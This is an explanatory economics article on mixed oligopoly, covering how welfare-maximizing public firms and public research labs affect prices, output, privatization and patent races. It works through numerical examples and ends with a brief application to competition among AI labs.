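# Mixed oligopoly: welfare-maximizing firms in competition with profit maximizers, from public enterprise to AI labs

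## What a mixed oligopoly is, and the tools for studying it

A mixed oligopoly is a market with few sellers in which at least one has an aim other than profit, usually the welfare of society. The rest try to earn as much profit as they can. Economists have studied such markets since 1966, mostly because a government that dislikes how a concentrated industry behaves can own just one of the sellers and let it compete, instead of regulating the industry or taking all of it over.

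New Zealand's home loan market is a mixed oligopoly. The main providers are four big private banks (ANZ, ASB, BNZ and Westpac) and the state-owned Kiwibank. After a 14-month study by the country's competition authority, the Commerce Commission's *Personal banking services market study* (2024) concluded that the big four do not face strong competition and that the market has no maverick, meaning a seller that unsettles the others by competing hard. Kiwibank was already in the market, so having a state-owned seller evidently doesn't guarantee lively competition. The Commission's *A stronger Kiwibank and open banking could shake up NZ banking sector* (2024) pointed to a stronger Kiwibank as a possible disruptor, which is a forecast rather than a measured effect. The government then agreed to explore ways of raising capital for Kiwibank, according to *Competition study into personal banking services*,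 a page by MBIE, the business ministry.

In the theory, a "public firm" is a firm that maximizes welfare, whoever owns it. Most of the literature is about state-owned companies, but a state-owned bank that maximizes profit like its rivals would not make its market mixed in this sense. Governments are often vague about what their companies are for. The OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State-Owned Enterprises 2024* (2024) reports that only 52% of the jurisdictions it covers have explicit reasons for owning stakes in companies.

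State-owned firms are common. The OECD counts 126 of them among the world's 500 largest companies by revenue, up from 34 in 2000. *Five ways governments can help state-owned enterprises lead on sustainability* (OECD, 2025) also gives the share as about a quarter. Eighty-six of the 126 are Chinese. In the OECD's member countries, companies with more than 25% public ownership make up 2% of stock-market value, but that figure leaves out unlisted companies, and 91 of the 126 have no publicly traded shares. It also leaves out public sellers that few people think of as companies. De Donder (2005), in the French survey *L'entreprise publique en concurrence*, lists hospitals, schools and the post as mixed markets in the United States. Supply Chain Dive (2026) puts the public Postal Service at 6.6 billion packages in 2025, just behind Amazon at 6.7 billion and well ahead of UPS and FedEx.

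### Two sellers and one price

A made-up market with two sellers is enough to introduce the tools. Both sell the same good. The price equals 10 minus the number of units that the two sell together; this is the demand side, and it means that sellers can only sell more by accepting a lower price. On the cost side, each firm's total cost is half the square of its output, so 2 units cost 2 to make and 4 units cost 8. *Marginal cost*, the cost of a little more output, therefore rises as a firm grows, and in this example it happens to equal the firm's output: a firm that makes 4 units pays about 4 per unit for a little more. (The set-up follows the model that De Fraja and Delbono introduced in 1989. The numbers are an illustration and describe no real industry.)

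Now suppose one of the two firms is public. It maximizes *welfare*, which here means consumer surplus plus the profits of all firms. *Consumer surplus* is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay. An extra unit is worth its price to the person who buys it, so welfare rises when the public firm makes more, as long as the price is above its marginal cost. The firm stops expanding when price equals marginal cost, which in this example means its output equals the price.

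When the private firm sells a little more, it earns the price on the extra units but lowers the price on everything else it sells. Per extra unit, that loss equals its current output, and so does its marginal cost. The firm therefore stops expanding when the price is twice its output, well before a welfare-maximizing firm would.

These two rules give each firm's *best response*, the output that best serves its aim given the rival's output. If the private firm makes 2.5 units, the public firm's best response is 3.75. The private firm's best response to 3.75 is about 2.08, and the public firm's best response to that is about 3.96. Repeating these steps leads to outputs of 4 for the public firm and 2 for the private one, with a price of 4. This pair of outputs is the *equilibrium*, where each is the best response to the other and neither firm has a reason to change. The steps are only a way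 of finding the equilibrium, since the model assumes *simultaneous moves*, where each firm picks its quantity without seeing the other's. Economists call this version, in which firms choose quantities, the Cournot model.

De Donder gives two reasons for modeling firms as choosing quantities, even though real firms post prices. First, if sellers of identical goods compete directly on price, the cheapest takes every customer, and even two profit maximizers end up charging the perfectly competitive price, which leaves a public firm nothing to fix. Second, under some conditions, a more realistic model in which firms build capacity and then set prices leads to the same result as the quantity model.

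Firms may also move in sequence. In the Stackelberg model, a *leader* commits to its quantity first, and a *follower* sees it and responds, so the leader can influence the follower's output. In the example, a public leader would make about 3.57 units, less than the 4 it makes under simultaneous moves, because it knows that the private firm will fill part of the gap at a lower marginal cost. Welfare rises slightly, from 32 to about 32.14. De Donder reports that, in a two-firm market, welfare is also higher when the private firm leads than when both firms move simultaneously.

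### What the public firm changes

Replacing the public firm with a second profit maximizer shows what the public firm corrects. Each firm then makes 2.5 units and the price is 5. A buyer would pay almost 5 for a bit more of the good, and either firm could make it at a marginal cost of about 2.5, but neither will, because the extra sales would lower the price on the rest of its output. Private oligopolists therefore produce too little even when they don't collude or break any rules. Welfare would be highest, at 33.33, if each firm made 3.33 units and the price were 3.33.

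The table sets the two versions side by side, and adds the same comparison for a market of four firms.

| Market | Price | Public firm's output | Each private firm's output | Consumer surplus | Total profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, both private | 5.00 | none | 2.50 | 12.50 | 18.75 | 31.25 |
| Two firms, one public | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 18.00 | 14.00 | 32.00 |
| Four firms, all private | 3.33 | none | 1.67 | 22.22 | 16.67 | 38.89 |
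| Four firms, one public | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.43 | 25.51 | 13.27 | 38.78 |

People who argue about public firms tend to run three questions together, and the table shows why they shouldn't.

The public firm lowers the price in both markets. This is an example of *discipline*, meaning that the public firm's presence moves the market outcome, or its rivals' conduct, closer to what would maximize welfare. With two firms, the gap between the price and the private firm's marginal cost also narrows, from 2.5 to 2.

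The public firm also reduces each private rival's output, from 2.5 units to 2 with two firms and from 1.67 to 1.43 with four. This is *crowding out*, which covers any case where private firms produce less, invest less or leave because the public firm is there. Discipline and crowding out can occur together. Here the public firm's extra output causes both, because it pushes the price down, and at a lower price the private firm wants to sell less. The private firm's output moves further from the 3.33 units that would be best for society, but the market as a whole gets closer to the best outcome.

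Whether it raises welfare depends on how production is divided between the firms as well as on total output. In the two-firm market, the public firm makes 4 units and the private firm makes 2, at a total cost of 10. If each had made 3, the same 6 units would have cost 9, so the uneven split wastes 1. With production shared equally, the sixth unit would have added 1.75 to welfare. Subtracting the waste leaves a net gain of 0.75, which raises welfare from 31.25 to 32.

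With four firms, the public firm instead reduces welfare slightly, from 38.89 to 38.78, even though the price falls and consumers gain. Competition among the private firms has already raised output, so the public firm has less to correct, but it still produces more than its share at a higher marginal cost. The size of the loss matters little in a made-up market, but the example shows that a lower price doesn't prove the public firm was a good idea.

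The reverse mistake is to take crowding out as proof of harm. Poyago-Theotoky, in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, works through a market in which every firm has the same constant marginal cost and no fixed costs. The public firm then supplies all the output at a price equal to that cost, private firms produce nothing at all, and welfare is as high as it can be. You could hardly have more crowding out than that. (She finds the result unsatisfactory as a picture of a mixed market, reasonably enough, since the mixture has gone. This is one reason why modellers prefer rising marginal costs, or a public firm with higher costs than its rivals.)

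In New Zealand, for example, a stronger Kiwibank might lower the cost of a home loan and might take business from the big four banks. Even if both effects were certain, we would still need to know what it costs each bank to make its loans before we could say whether the country was better off.

The welfare measure deserves some suspicion because it counts a dollar of profit the same as a dollar saved by a borrower. In the two-firm market, the firms' loss of 4.75 therefore offsets most of the consumers' gain of 5.5. De Donder thinks ignoring distribution is especially open to criticism, because governments plainly care about who gets what. He also notes that the models assume every firm knows the demand and every firm's costs. The example also assumes, for convenience, that public and private firms have identical costs. Both surveys report mixed evidence on whether public firms are less efficient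 than private ones.

### Too much research, or too little

Private oligopolists can get research wrong as well as output, and they can do too much research or too little.

Suppose a discovery is worth 100, to society and to whoever patents it, and a laboratory can make it for certain at a cost of 30. One laboratory working alone produces a net gain of 70. A second laboratory now considers joining. It would have an even chance of getting there first, so it can expect 50 for an outlay of 30, and it joins. If the discovery arrives no sooner as a result, society has spent another 30 and got nothing for it. What the second laboratory expects to win is exactly what the first one expects to lose. This is a *patent race*, a research contest in which the first to succeed takes the prize, and Poyago-Theotoky describes the general result: where secrecy or strong patents stop knowledge from leaking,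 firms tend to invest too much in research as they try to get ahead of each other. (The example is deliberately stark. A second laboratory that brought the discovery forward, or might succeed where the first one failed, would be worth something.)

Without the patent, the problem is reversed, and firms may do too little research. Suppose the discovery still costs 30 but saves each of two firms 20, and either can copy it freely from the other. Society would gain 40 at a cost of 30, but the firm that does the research would get back only 20. Both firms would therefore rather wait for the other to do it, and the discovery may never be made. Knowledge that rivals can use without paying is a *spillover*. The larger the spillover, the weaker the incentive to do research.

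A public laboratory could in principle help with either failure, since it doesn't need to win the prize and doesn't mind if others copy. To raise welfare, it would have to reduce *total effort*, the research of all competitors added together, in the race, but increase it where copying is the problem. So you can't conclude much from a finding that public research crowds out private research until you know which failure the market had. If private firms were duplicating each other's work, a government should want some crowding out.

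Economists now ask the same questions about AI labs because both research failures seem to have counterparts in AI development. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that rivalry can push developers to release a risky system too early, or make each hold back in the hope of learning from the other's release. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. It finds that the entry of a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some environments, so it is necessary to ask how that developer would change its rivals' behavior.

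## The public firm as regulator, and how it can lower welfare, 1966 to 1989

The theory starts with Merrill and Schneider (1966), who asked in *Government Firms in Oligopoly Industries* what would happen if the government ran one competing firm in an industry whose private firms collude. In their model, every firm has the same constant unit cost and can't produce beyond its capacity. Capuano and De Feo (2006), in *Mixed duopoly, privatization and the shadow cost of public funds*, report the result that the public firm can lower the price and raise total output while every firm still makes a profit.

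For example, suppose the price is 10 minus total output and each unit costs 2 to make. Private firms that collude perfectly will sell 4 units at a price of 6. If a public firm then opens with a capacity of 3 units and sells all of them, the private firms do best by cutting their output to 2.5 units. The price falls to 4.5, which is still well above cost.

Economists disagree about what this first public firm was trying to maximize. *Cournot-Bertrand Comparison in a Mixed Oligopoly* (Haraguchi and Matsumura, 2015) describes it as a welfare maximizer, but Delbono's *Efficienza in oligopolio* says this is the one early model that doesn't assume welfare maximization. The disagreement makes no difference in the made-up market, because a firm maximizing welfare and a firm maximizing output would both run at full capacity.

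### Regulating from inside the market

Harris and Wiens (1980), in *Government Enterprise*, found almost nothing else written on the question since 1966. They were looking for a way to stop each firm from holding back output because it knows that extra sales would lower its own price. Antitrust law can forbid firms from colluding to do this, but not from doing it independently.

Their public firm calculates the total output at which price would equal marginal cost throughout the industry, then announces that it will produce whatever part of this target the private firms don't. In the earlier two-firm market with rising marginal costs (the baseline example from here on), the target is 6.67 units, which sell at 3.33. If the private firm sells one unit less to keep the price up, the public firm sells one unit more, and the price doesn't change. The private firm therefore gains nothing by holding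 back, and it expands until its marginal cost reaches 3.33, which happens at 3.33 units. The public firm makes the other 3.33, and welfare is at its maximum of 33.33. The scheme also works with several private firms, and each one's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do.

But private firms have to believe the announcement. Suppose the private firm tests it by making only 2.5 units. To keep its word, the public firm must then make 4.17 units, and the last unit costs 4.17 to make but sells for 3.33. A firm that maximized welfare at that point would make 3.75 units and let the price rise. So the scheme needs a public firm that can bind itself to a rule it may later want to break.

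The public firm also has to find the right target, which Harris and Wiens show it could do by trial and error, knowing only the market demand and its own costs. Say it starts with a target of 6 units, which gives a price of 4. The private firm makes 4 units and the public firm makes the remaining 2. The public firm's marginal cost is then 2, well below the price, so it should raise the target. At a target of 7, its marginal cost would be 4 and the price 3, so it should lower the target. If the adjustments are small, welfare rises with each one.

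This works only as long as the private firms don't anticipate how the public firm will respond. Harris and Wiens admit that a far-sighted private firm could produce less to push up the public firm's marginal cost, which would lead the public firm to lower its target and so raise the price. They still see advantages over a regulator who fixes the price. The public firm knows its own costs, which help it estimate its rivals' costs if they all use similar technology. It can also correct a wrong estimate by changing its output until supply meets demand, whereas a regulator who picks the wrong price causes shortages or unsold goods.

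In another line of work, economists assumed that the public firm commits to a quantity first, and concluded that it should depart from marginal-cost pricing. In Beato and Mas-Colell's 1984 model of two firms with rising marginal costs, the private firm instead commits first, and the public firm follows by setting price equal to marginal cost. Capuano and De Feo report that Beato and Mas-Colell gave conditions under which welfare is higher when the public firm follows than when it leads.

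The baseline example meets those conditions. For each extra unit the private firm sells, a public follower cuts its output by half a unit, so the price falls by only 0.5. The private firm makes 2.5 units and the public firm makes 3.75. Welfare is 32.81, compared with 32.14 when the public firm leads.

In all these versions, the private firm's output depends on how far it expects the price to fall when it sells one more unit. Under the Harris and Wiens rule, the price doesn't fall at all, and the private firm makes 3.33 units. Against a public follower, the price falls by half as much as usual, and the private firm makes 2.5. When both firms move simultaneously, the private firm takes the public firm's output as given and expects the price to fall by the full amount, so it makes only 2. This last case, the least favorable to the public firm, became the standard one.

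### Keeping the private firms in the market

Merrill and Schneider's capacity limits prevented the public firm from serving everyone. Without those limits, private firms stop producing if all firms have the same constant unit cost, as in the market that Poyago-Theotoky analyzes. In her proof, the public firm expands for as long as the price is above unit cost, so in equilibrium price equals unit cost. A private firm that sold anything at that price would earn nothing, and it could do better by selling slightly less and letting the price rise. Private firms therefore sell nothing in equilibrium. With a unit cost of 2 and a price of 10 minus total output, the public firm makes all 8 units. If there were several public firms, even a small fixed cost would leave just one of them producing.

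This is useless as a guide to policy. The model includes no benefit from a second firm, so it implies that every industry should be a public monopoly.

Models usually keep private firms in the market alongside a public firm by assuming that marginal costs rise, which stops a single firm from serving the whole market cheaply, or that the public firm is less efficient. Capuano and De Feo think constant marginal costs are more realistic for many of the industrial markets where public and private firms have competed. Willner (2007), in *A Mixed Oligopoly Where Private Firms Survive Welfare Maximisation*, questions both assumptions and argues that they explain why conventional models usually predict only modest gains from a public firm. He instead changes the measure of welfare to include how the gains are distributed, which lets public and private firms coexist without either assumption.

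### Why maximizing welfare can reduce it

Most of the later literature adopted rising marginal cost as the fix, from De Fraja and Delbono's *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly* (1989). One public firm competes with *n* identical private firms, and all of them choose quantities simultaneously. The price is *a* minus total output. Producing *q* units costs a firm (*k*/2)*q*², so its marginal cost is *kq*. The baseline example has *a* = 10 and *k* = 1.

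The firms stop expanding at the same points as in the two-firm example. For the public firm, the price p equals marginal cost:

p = kq₀, so q₀ = p/k

For a private firm, the price minus its own output equals marginal cost:

p − q₁ = kq₁, so q₁ = p/(1 + k)

The price has to be consistent with these outputs, which means that p = a − q₀ − nq₁. Solving the three equations gives

q₀ = a(1 + k) / [(1 + k)² + nk]

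q₁ = ak / [(1 + k)² + nk]

(Readers who check this against Poyago-Theotoky's survey will find the denominator misprinted there as (1 + k²) + nk. In the two-firm example the misprint would give a total output of 10 and a price of zero.)

The public firm always makes (1 + k)/k times as much as each private rival, which is twice as much in the baseline example. If the government privatizes it and the new owners maximize profit, each of the n + 1 firms makes a/(2 + k + n). With one rival, the privatized firm's output falls from 4 to 2.5 and the rival's rises from 2 to 2.5. Privatization therefore gives up the gain from extra output but ends the waste from splitting production unequally.

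The table extends the earlier calculation of the gain and the waste to more rivals. As before, the gain is calculated as if the firms shared the higher output equally, and the waste is the extra cost that arises because they don't. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Private rivals | Total output with public firm | Total output after privatization | Gain from extra output | Waste from unequal split | Welfare with public firm | Welfare after privatization |
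|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 32.00 | 31.25 |
| 2 | 6.67 | 6.00 | 1.04 | 0.93 | 36.11 | 36.00 |
| 3 | 7.14 | 6.67 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 38.78 | 38.89 |
| 5 | 7.78 | 7.50 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 41.98 | 42.19 |

Both effects shrink as the number of rivals grows, but the gain shrinks faster, because competition between private firms leaves the public firm less to correct. With three or more rivals, the waste is larger than the gain, and the government would do better to sell the firm even though its new owners would be no more efficient.

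The threshold of three rivals depends on how steeply marginal cost rises. If it rises twice as steeply as in the baseline example (k is 2), the public firm still helps slightly with three rivals and does harm with four. If it rises five times as steeply, the harm begins at seven. The size of the market doesn't affect the threshold, and neither do fixed costs, since the same number of firms pay them before and after privatization. The losses are small. In the baseline example they peak with five rivals, at about half a percent of welfare, while the gain with one rival is 2.4%. The result is therefore a good reason not to assume that a public firm must help, but it gives little reason to expect serious damage from one.

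A firm can reduce welfare by trying to maximize it, a result that De Fraja and Delbono (1986) called "rather paradoxical" in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Welfare Maximizing Oligopolist*, an earlier version of the work. The public firm chooses the best output given what its rivals produce, but they produce so little because they expect it to produce so much. With three rivals, the public firm's last unit costs 2.86 to make and sells for 2.86, so society would lose almost nothing if the firm made slightly less. A private firm's next unit would cost only about 1.43 and sell for about 2.86. If the public firm could commit in advance to producing slightly less, its rivals would expand and welfare would rise, but it can't do so when all firms move simultaneously.

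Privatization is a crude way to make the public firm produce less. De Fraja and Delbono also considered a public firm that commits to its output first, and a government that controls the entire industry. In the baseline example with three private rivals, welfare is 38.78 with simultaneous moves, 38.89 after privatization, 39.06 when the public firm commits first, and 40 when the government runs all four firms. Delbono reports that committing first gives higher welfare than privatization generally in their model. The argument for selling an equally efficient public firm therefore depends on the firm being unable to commit to its output first.

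Complete nationalization ranks first only because the model assumes that ownership doesn't affect costs. Delbono expects it to do more harm than the model implies, because he thinks costs depend more on whether a firm has rivals than on who owns it, and a public monopoly has none. He therefore argues for a mixed market, which keeps some rivalry.

### When the public firm has higher costs

The other repair, giving the public firm a higher unit cost, leads to the same problem. In Poyago-Theotoky's two-firm version, the private firm makes the good at no cost and the public firm pays c per unit. In equilibrium the price is c, the private firm makes c units and the public firm makes a − 2c. The public firm supplies most of the market unless the cost gap is large, even though the private firm could make the same units at no cost.

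Suppose again that a is 10 and c is 2. The public firm makes 6 units, the private firm makes 2, and welfare is 36. If the government privatizes the public firm and its costs stay the same, it cuts its output to 2 units and its rival expands to 4. The price doubles from 2 to 4, which hurts consumers, but welfare rises to 38 because the lower-cost firm now makes most of the output. If the public firm's unit cost is 1 instead, privatization lowers welfare from 41.5 to 40.6. At a unit cost of 1.25, privatization leaves welfare unchanged.

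If privatization also eliminated the cost gap, the case for selling would be stronger, and the public firm would be worth keeping only if its unit cost were below about 0.61. According to Poyago-Theotoky, De Fraja concluded more generally in 1991 that privatization is worthwhile when the cost gap, and so the saving from closing it, is big enough. He later argued that the gap might not exist, because a government that cares about consumers as well as profit gains more from a given cost reduction than a private owner does, and so may push its managers harder.

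A public firm that charges its unit cost also can't recover its fixed costs. If each firm in the example where c is 2 has a fixed cost of 4, the public firm loses 4, which taxpayers have to cover. In 1989 Cremer, Marchand and Thisse analyzed public firms that aren't allowed to make a loss. In the example, such a firm would cut its output from 6 units to 4. Its rival would expand from 2 units to 3, and the price would rise from 2 to 3. The public firm would then earn a margin of 1 on each of its 4 units, just enough to cover its fixed cost.

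According to Capuano and De Feo, that paper finds that nationalizing at least one private firm always raises welfare. They describe its public firms as maximizing consumer surplus, while Poyago-Theotoky says total surplus. She also stresses that the ban on losses limits what additional public firms can achieve. The welfare result depends heavily on how the model treats the public firm's higher unit cost. Cremer and his colleagues count it as a transfer from the government to the firm's workers, not as a loss to society.

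On that assumption, nationalization raises welfare in the example from 36.4, when both firms are private and neither pays the extra 2 per unit, to 37.5 with the break-even public firm. If the extra 2 is wasted, nationalization lowers welfare to 29.5. Output, prices and the public firm's accounts are identical in the two cases, so you can't tell them apart without finding out where the money goes.

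Capuano and De Feo's own model treats the higher cost as waste, but it also includes the harm that taxes do. If raising one euro in tax costs society more than one euro, each euro of a public firm's profit or loss also counts for more than one euro. The firm should then pursue profit as well as welfare, which means giving up some output. They find that even an inefficient public firm can be better than a privatized one that has become fully efficient. Where firms also choose when to move, privatization without efficiency gains always lowers welfare. The model assumes that the government sells the firm for everything it will earn, which favors privatization and so makes the finding more convincing.

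### Choosing prices instead of quantities

Delbono himself warned that the early results weren't robust to changes in the assumptions. But according to Poyago-Theotoky, Matsumura and Shimizu confirmed the finding about privatization in 2010 with more than one public firm, with different costs for public and private firms, and with products that aren't identical.

Price competition is a more serious challenge. In Haraguchi and Matsumura's model, one public firm and any number of private ones make similar but not identical products at constant unit costs. Welfare is always higher when the firms choose prices than when they choose quantities. One reason is that the public firm no longer sets its price equal to its marginal cost but above it. The higher price moves some of its customers to private firms, which are selling too little. This raises welfare and narrows the gap between public and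 private output.

Their equations can also be used to calculate the effect of privatization. With ten private rivals, equal costs for all firms and products halfway between unrelated and identical, privatization raises welfare by about 0.8% if firms choose quantities, much as De Fraja and Delbono's work would suggest. If they choose prices, it lowers welfare very slightly. (These figures are an illustration worked out from the model, like the numerical examples above.) With equal costs, the public firm never lowers welfare in the price version, however many rivals it has. Private firms respond to its low price by lowering their own, and given those prices the public firm picks the price that is best for society. It can lower welfare only when rivals respond by producing less, as they do when firms choose quantities.

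It is hard to say in general which version is closer to real markets. Haraguchi and Matsumura also let each firm decide whether to commit to a price or a quantity. The public firm always chooses a price, which conflicts with the standard model, where every firm chooses a quantity. But firms that have to build capacity before they can sell are in effect choosing quantities, as De Donder's defense of the quantity model implies. A public power company that builds one more plant may well deter a private rival from building its own, while a public bank that cuts its mortgage rate is more likely to make other banks cut theirs.

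## Public laboratories in patent races, 1993 to 2020

How much a public lab helps depends heavily on whether private labs respond to its effort by working harder or easing off. Economists have modeled both responses. They also disagree about whether the public lab does more or less research than its private rival. Most of these disagreements come from a few assumptions about what a losing lab gets and what extra effort achieves.

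### How a race works

In the standard model of a patent race, two labs look for the same discovery and neither knows how long it will take. Each picks a level of effort, which sets its *hazard rate*, the chance per year of making the discovery if nobody has made it yet. A lab with a hazard rate of 0.5, working alone, would take two years on average to make the discovery. Both labs pay for research until one of them succeeds and takes the whole prize.

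Say that a lab works at a hazard rate of a, which costs it c(a) a year, and that its rival works at b. The prize is worth V, and r is the annual discount rate. For the lab, being in the race is worth

R = [aV − c(a)] / (r + a + b)

The numerator is the lab's expected gain per year while the race lasts. Dividing it by the denominator gives the total expected gain, where later gains count for less and gains stop when either lab succeeds.

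A little more effort raises the lab's chance of winning V now. But winning ends the race, so the lab gives up R, the value of still being in it. It therefore increases its effort until the marginal cost of effort equals V − R.

If the rival speeds up, the lab is more likely to lose soon, so R falls, V − R rises, and the lab speeds up too. *Essays on Mixed Oligopoly and Agricultural R&D* (Naseem, 2002) puts the main race models into a common form, and its equations confirm that a private lab in a winner-takes-all race increases its effort when its rival does.

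Two labs can therefore push each other well past the point that makes sense for society. How much of their spending is wasted depends on the discovery. IPdigIT's *Patent races pros and cons* (2014) distinguishes scarce ideas, which have no good substitute, from ideas that somebody else would probably have had anyway. (The discovery itself does no harm in these models, however hastily a lab makes it. Economists added that possibility later, for AI.)

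### A lab that doesn't need to win

Delbono and Denicolò (1991), in *Regulating Innovative Activity*, a working paper that they published as an article in 1993, replaced one of the two private labs with a public one. The public lab values the discovery whoever makes it, and it counts the costs of both labs. In the notation above, the race is worth this much to it:

[(a + b)V − c(a) − c(b)] / (r + a + b)

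This is more than R, because the public lab also benefits if its rival wins. The public lab has more to lose by ending the race early, so it puts in less effort than a private lab would in the same position. The private lab then faces a slower rival and slows down too. Delbono and Denicolò conclude that both labs invest less than two private labs would, and that the discovery comes later on average but welfare is higher.

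An example with made-up numbers illustrates how large the effects can be. Suppose the prize is 1, the discount rate is 10%, and a hazard rate of *a* costs *a*²/2 per year.

| Labs | Hazard rate of first lab | Hazard rate of second lab | Average wait in years | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both private | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| First public, second private | 0.32 | 0.59 | 1.10 | 0.68 |
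| Best for society | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.85 | 0.73 |

The public lab more than halves the loss from racing, mostly by doing less research itself. It wins only about a third of the races, and the discovery takes about 50% longer than with two private labs, so a minister who judged the lab by its discoveries would think it was failing.

The result assumes that the prize equals the discovery's full value to society. Naseem reports that Delbono and Denicolò justify this by supposing that a private winner can charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay, while a public winner maximizes welfare in the product market too. Private labs then never have too little incentive to do research, so a public lab can improve matters only by leading them to do less. This is a strong assumption because few patent holders can charge every buyer a different price.

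In Ishibashi and Matsumura (2006), the labs choose both the size of the innovation and how much to spend on it. According to Poyago-Theotoky's summary, the public institute spends more than is best for society and aims for innovations that are too small.

The public lab in the table also exceeds the social optimum, at 0.32 compared with 0.27, even though it aims to maximize welfare. It takes its private rival's haste as given. The rival's high spending makes each further year of the race expensive for society, so the public lab hurries to end the race. The same reasoning could explain the small innovations, since a lab in a hurry will prefer a quick, modest discovery to a slow, important one.

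If the public lab could commit to less effort, its rival would slow down and welfare would rise. De Fraja and Delbono found the same problem with output. Ishibashi and Matsumura still argue against privatizing the lab, a position that would make sense if a private owner would hurry even more because it loses out when the rival wins.

### When the loser can copy

Where patents don't keep imitators out, private labs may do too little research because each waits for the others to do it. *Research-and-Development Competition in a Mixed Duopoly under Uncertainty and Easy Imitation* (Poyago-Theotoky, 1998) shows that a public firm can help here too, but by investing more than its private rival. It has no reason to wait for its rival to do the research, because it gives its own spending no more weight than anyone else's.

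Naseem makes the two results comparable by adding a parameter α, the share of the discovery's value that the private lab gets if the public lab wins. α is 0 in Delbono and Denicolò's model and 1 in Poyago-Theotoky's. In the numerical race above, raising α from 0 to 1 cuts the private lab's hazard rate from 0.59 to 0.21. The public lab's falls only from 0.32 to 0.27, so it now makes more effort than its rival. Total effort is 0.48, slightly below the optimum of 0.54, whereas under strong patents (α = 0) it was far above the optimum.

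If αV is smaller than R, the private lab would rather still be racing than see the public lab win, so it works harder when the public lab does. If αV is larger than R, the private lab would rather see the public lab win, so it eases off when the public lab works harder. The switch comes only when α reaches 0.89 in an example of Naseem's with a large prize, and at 0.64 in the race above. Some copying is therefore compatible with Delbono and Denicolò's account of how private labs react. The reaction reverses only once copying gives a private lab most of what it could have got by winning.

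Even then, the reversal assumes that a lab can copy without doing any research. In a second version of his model, Naseem supposes that a lab needs its own expertise to use another lab's discovery. If expertise grows with effort in the same way as the hazard rate does, the private lab always responds to more public research by doing more itself. In a third version, public research makes the private lab's own research cheaper during the race, which also leads it to do more.

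So it isn't enough to know that public knowledge leaks. If rivals can take the finished discovery for nothing, public research tends to discourage theirs, but if they learn from work in progress, it can encourage them. (Naseem gets these results partly by choosing convenient mathematical forms, so they show what can happen and not what must.)

A public lab also has some control over α. It can raise α by publishing its discovery, or lower α for everyone else by patenting the discovery and licensing it to a single company. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 encouraged American universities to commercialize publicly funded inventions. Naseem reports that they received about 250 patents a year before the act and about 2,000 in 1998. A university that patents its discoveries moves its field closer to the race that Delbono and Denicolò describe. The public genome project did the opposite when it published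 its data while competing with the company Celera.

According to Naseem, welfare in Poyago-Theotoky's model can be higher or lower with the public lab than with a second private one, depending on the size of the reward, so easier copying doesn't guarantee that the public lab is better.

### When a public lab raises total effort

A simpler contest, built for this reference, locates the point at which a public lab switches from reducing total effort to raising it. Two labs each make one attempt at a discovery. Each lab picks its probability of success, x, at a cost of x²/2. The private prize is 0.5, and the labs split it if both succeed. The set-up is close to one in *Public regulation of R&D racings* (Bontems and Vercammen, 2006), an unfinished conference paper on agricultural biotechnology.

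If the rival's probability of success is y, a private lab can expect to keep the whole prize when the rival fails and half of it when the rival succeeds. Its best response is

x = 0.5(1 − y/2)

Two private labs therefore choose 0.40 each. A public lab cares about S, the discovery's value to society. Its own success adds S when the rival fails, but adds nothing when the rival succeeds, because society needs the discovery only once. Its best response is

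x = S(1 − y)

The table compares a discovery that is worth exactly the private prize to society with one that is worth 0.8.

| Value to society | Labs | First lab | Second lab | Total effort | Chance of discovery | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both private | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | First public, second private | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.163 |
| 0.8 | Both private | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.352 |
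| 0.8 | First public, second private | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.69 | 0.355 |

The public lab reduces total effort when the discovery is worth 0.5 and raises it when the discovery is worth 0.8. The effect changes sign at a value of two-thirds, where the public lab chooses an effort of 0.40, as a private lab would.

A private lab ignores two effects of its research. If its rival fails, the lab's discovery creates value that it can't capture, S − 0.5. If both succeed, the lab takes half of the prize from its rival. Ignoring the first effect leads to too little research, and ignoring the second leads to too much. When the rival's probability of success is 0.40, the expected uncaptured value is 0.6 × (S − 0.5) and the rival's expected loss is 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.1. The two are equal when S is two-thirds.

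A public lab therefore raises total effort if the value a private winner would fail to capture exceeds the prize money that winner would take from its rival. For a prize of V, the condition in this contest is S > 2V/(2 − V), which matches a threshold Bontems and Vercammen derive. Under Delbono and Denicolò's assumption, S equals V, so the public lab always reduces total effort.

The private lab partly offsets changes in the public lab's effort. For every 0.1 the public lab adds, the private lab cuts 0.025, so there is some crowding out but total effort still rises. When the public lab cuts its effort, the private lab increases its own from 0.40 to 0.43. In Delbono and Denicolò's race, the private lab would have cut its effort too.

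The difference arises because a lab that fails can try again in the race but not in the one-shot contest. In the contest, a less active public lab gives the private lab a better chance of winning an undivided prize, which raises the expected return on each unit of effort. In the race, a slower public lab makes the chance to try again more valuable, so the private lab can save money by working more slowly.

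The race also makes it much harder for a public lab to justify raising total effort. In the one-shot contest it does so once the discovery is worth 1.33 times the prize. In the numerical race with the 10% discount rate, the discovery would have to be worth about 5.5 times the prize. Somebody will eventually make the discovery in the race, so extra effort only brings it forward, but in the one-shot contest extra effort can determine whether anyone makes it at all. Before deciding whether a public lab should push or hold back, it would therefore help to know whether the discovery is coming anyway. (If the public lab did push harder in the race, its private rival would respond by pushing harder too.)

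The welfare gains in the one-shot contest are small, about 2% in the first case and under 1% in the second, partly because the two labs end up with unequal effort, which is expensive when costs rise with effort. Bontems and Vercammen show that a tax or subsidy on the private prize avoids this by changing the effort of two private labs equally. In the example, a 20% tax when the discovery is worth 0.5, or a subsidy of about 14% when it is worth 0.8, would produce the best possible outcome with no public lab.

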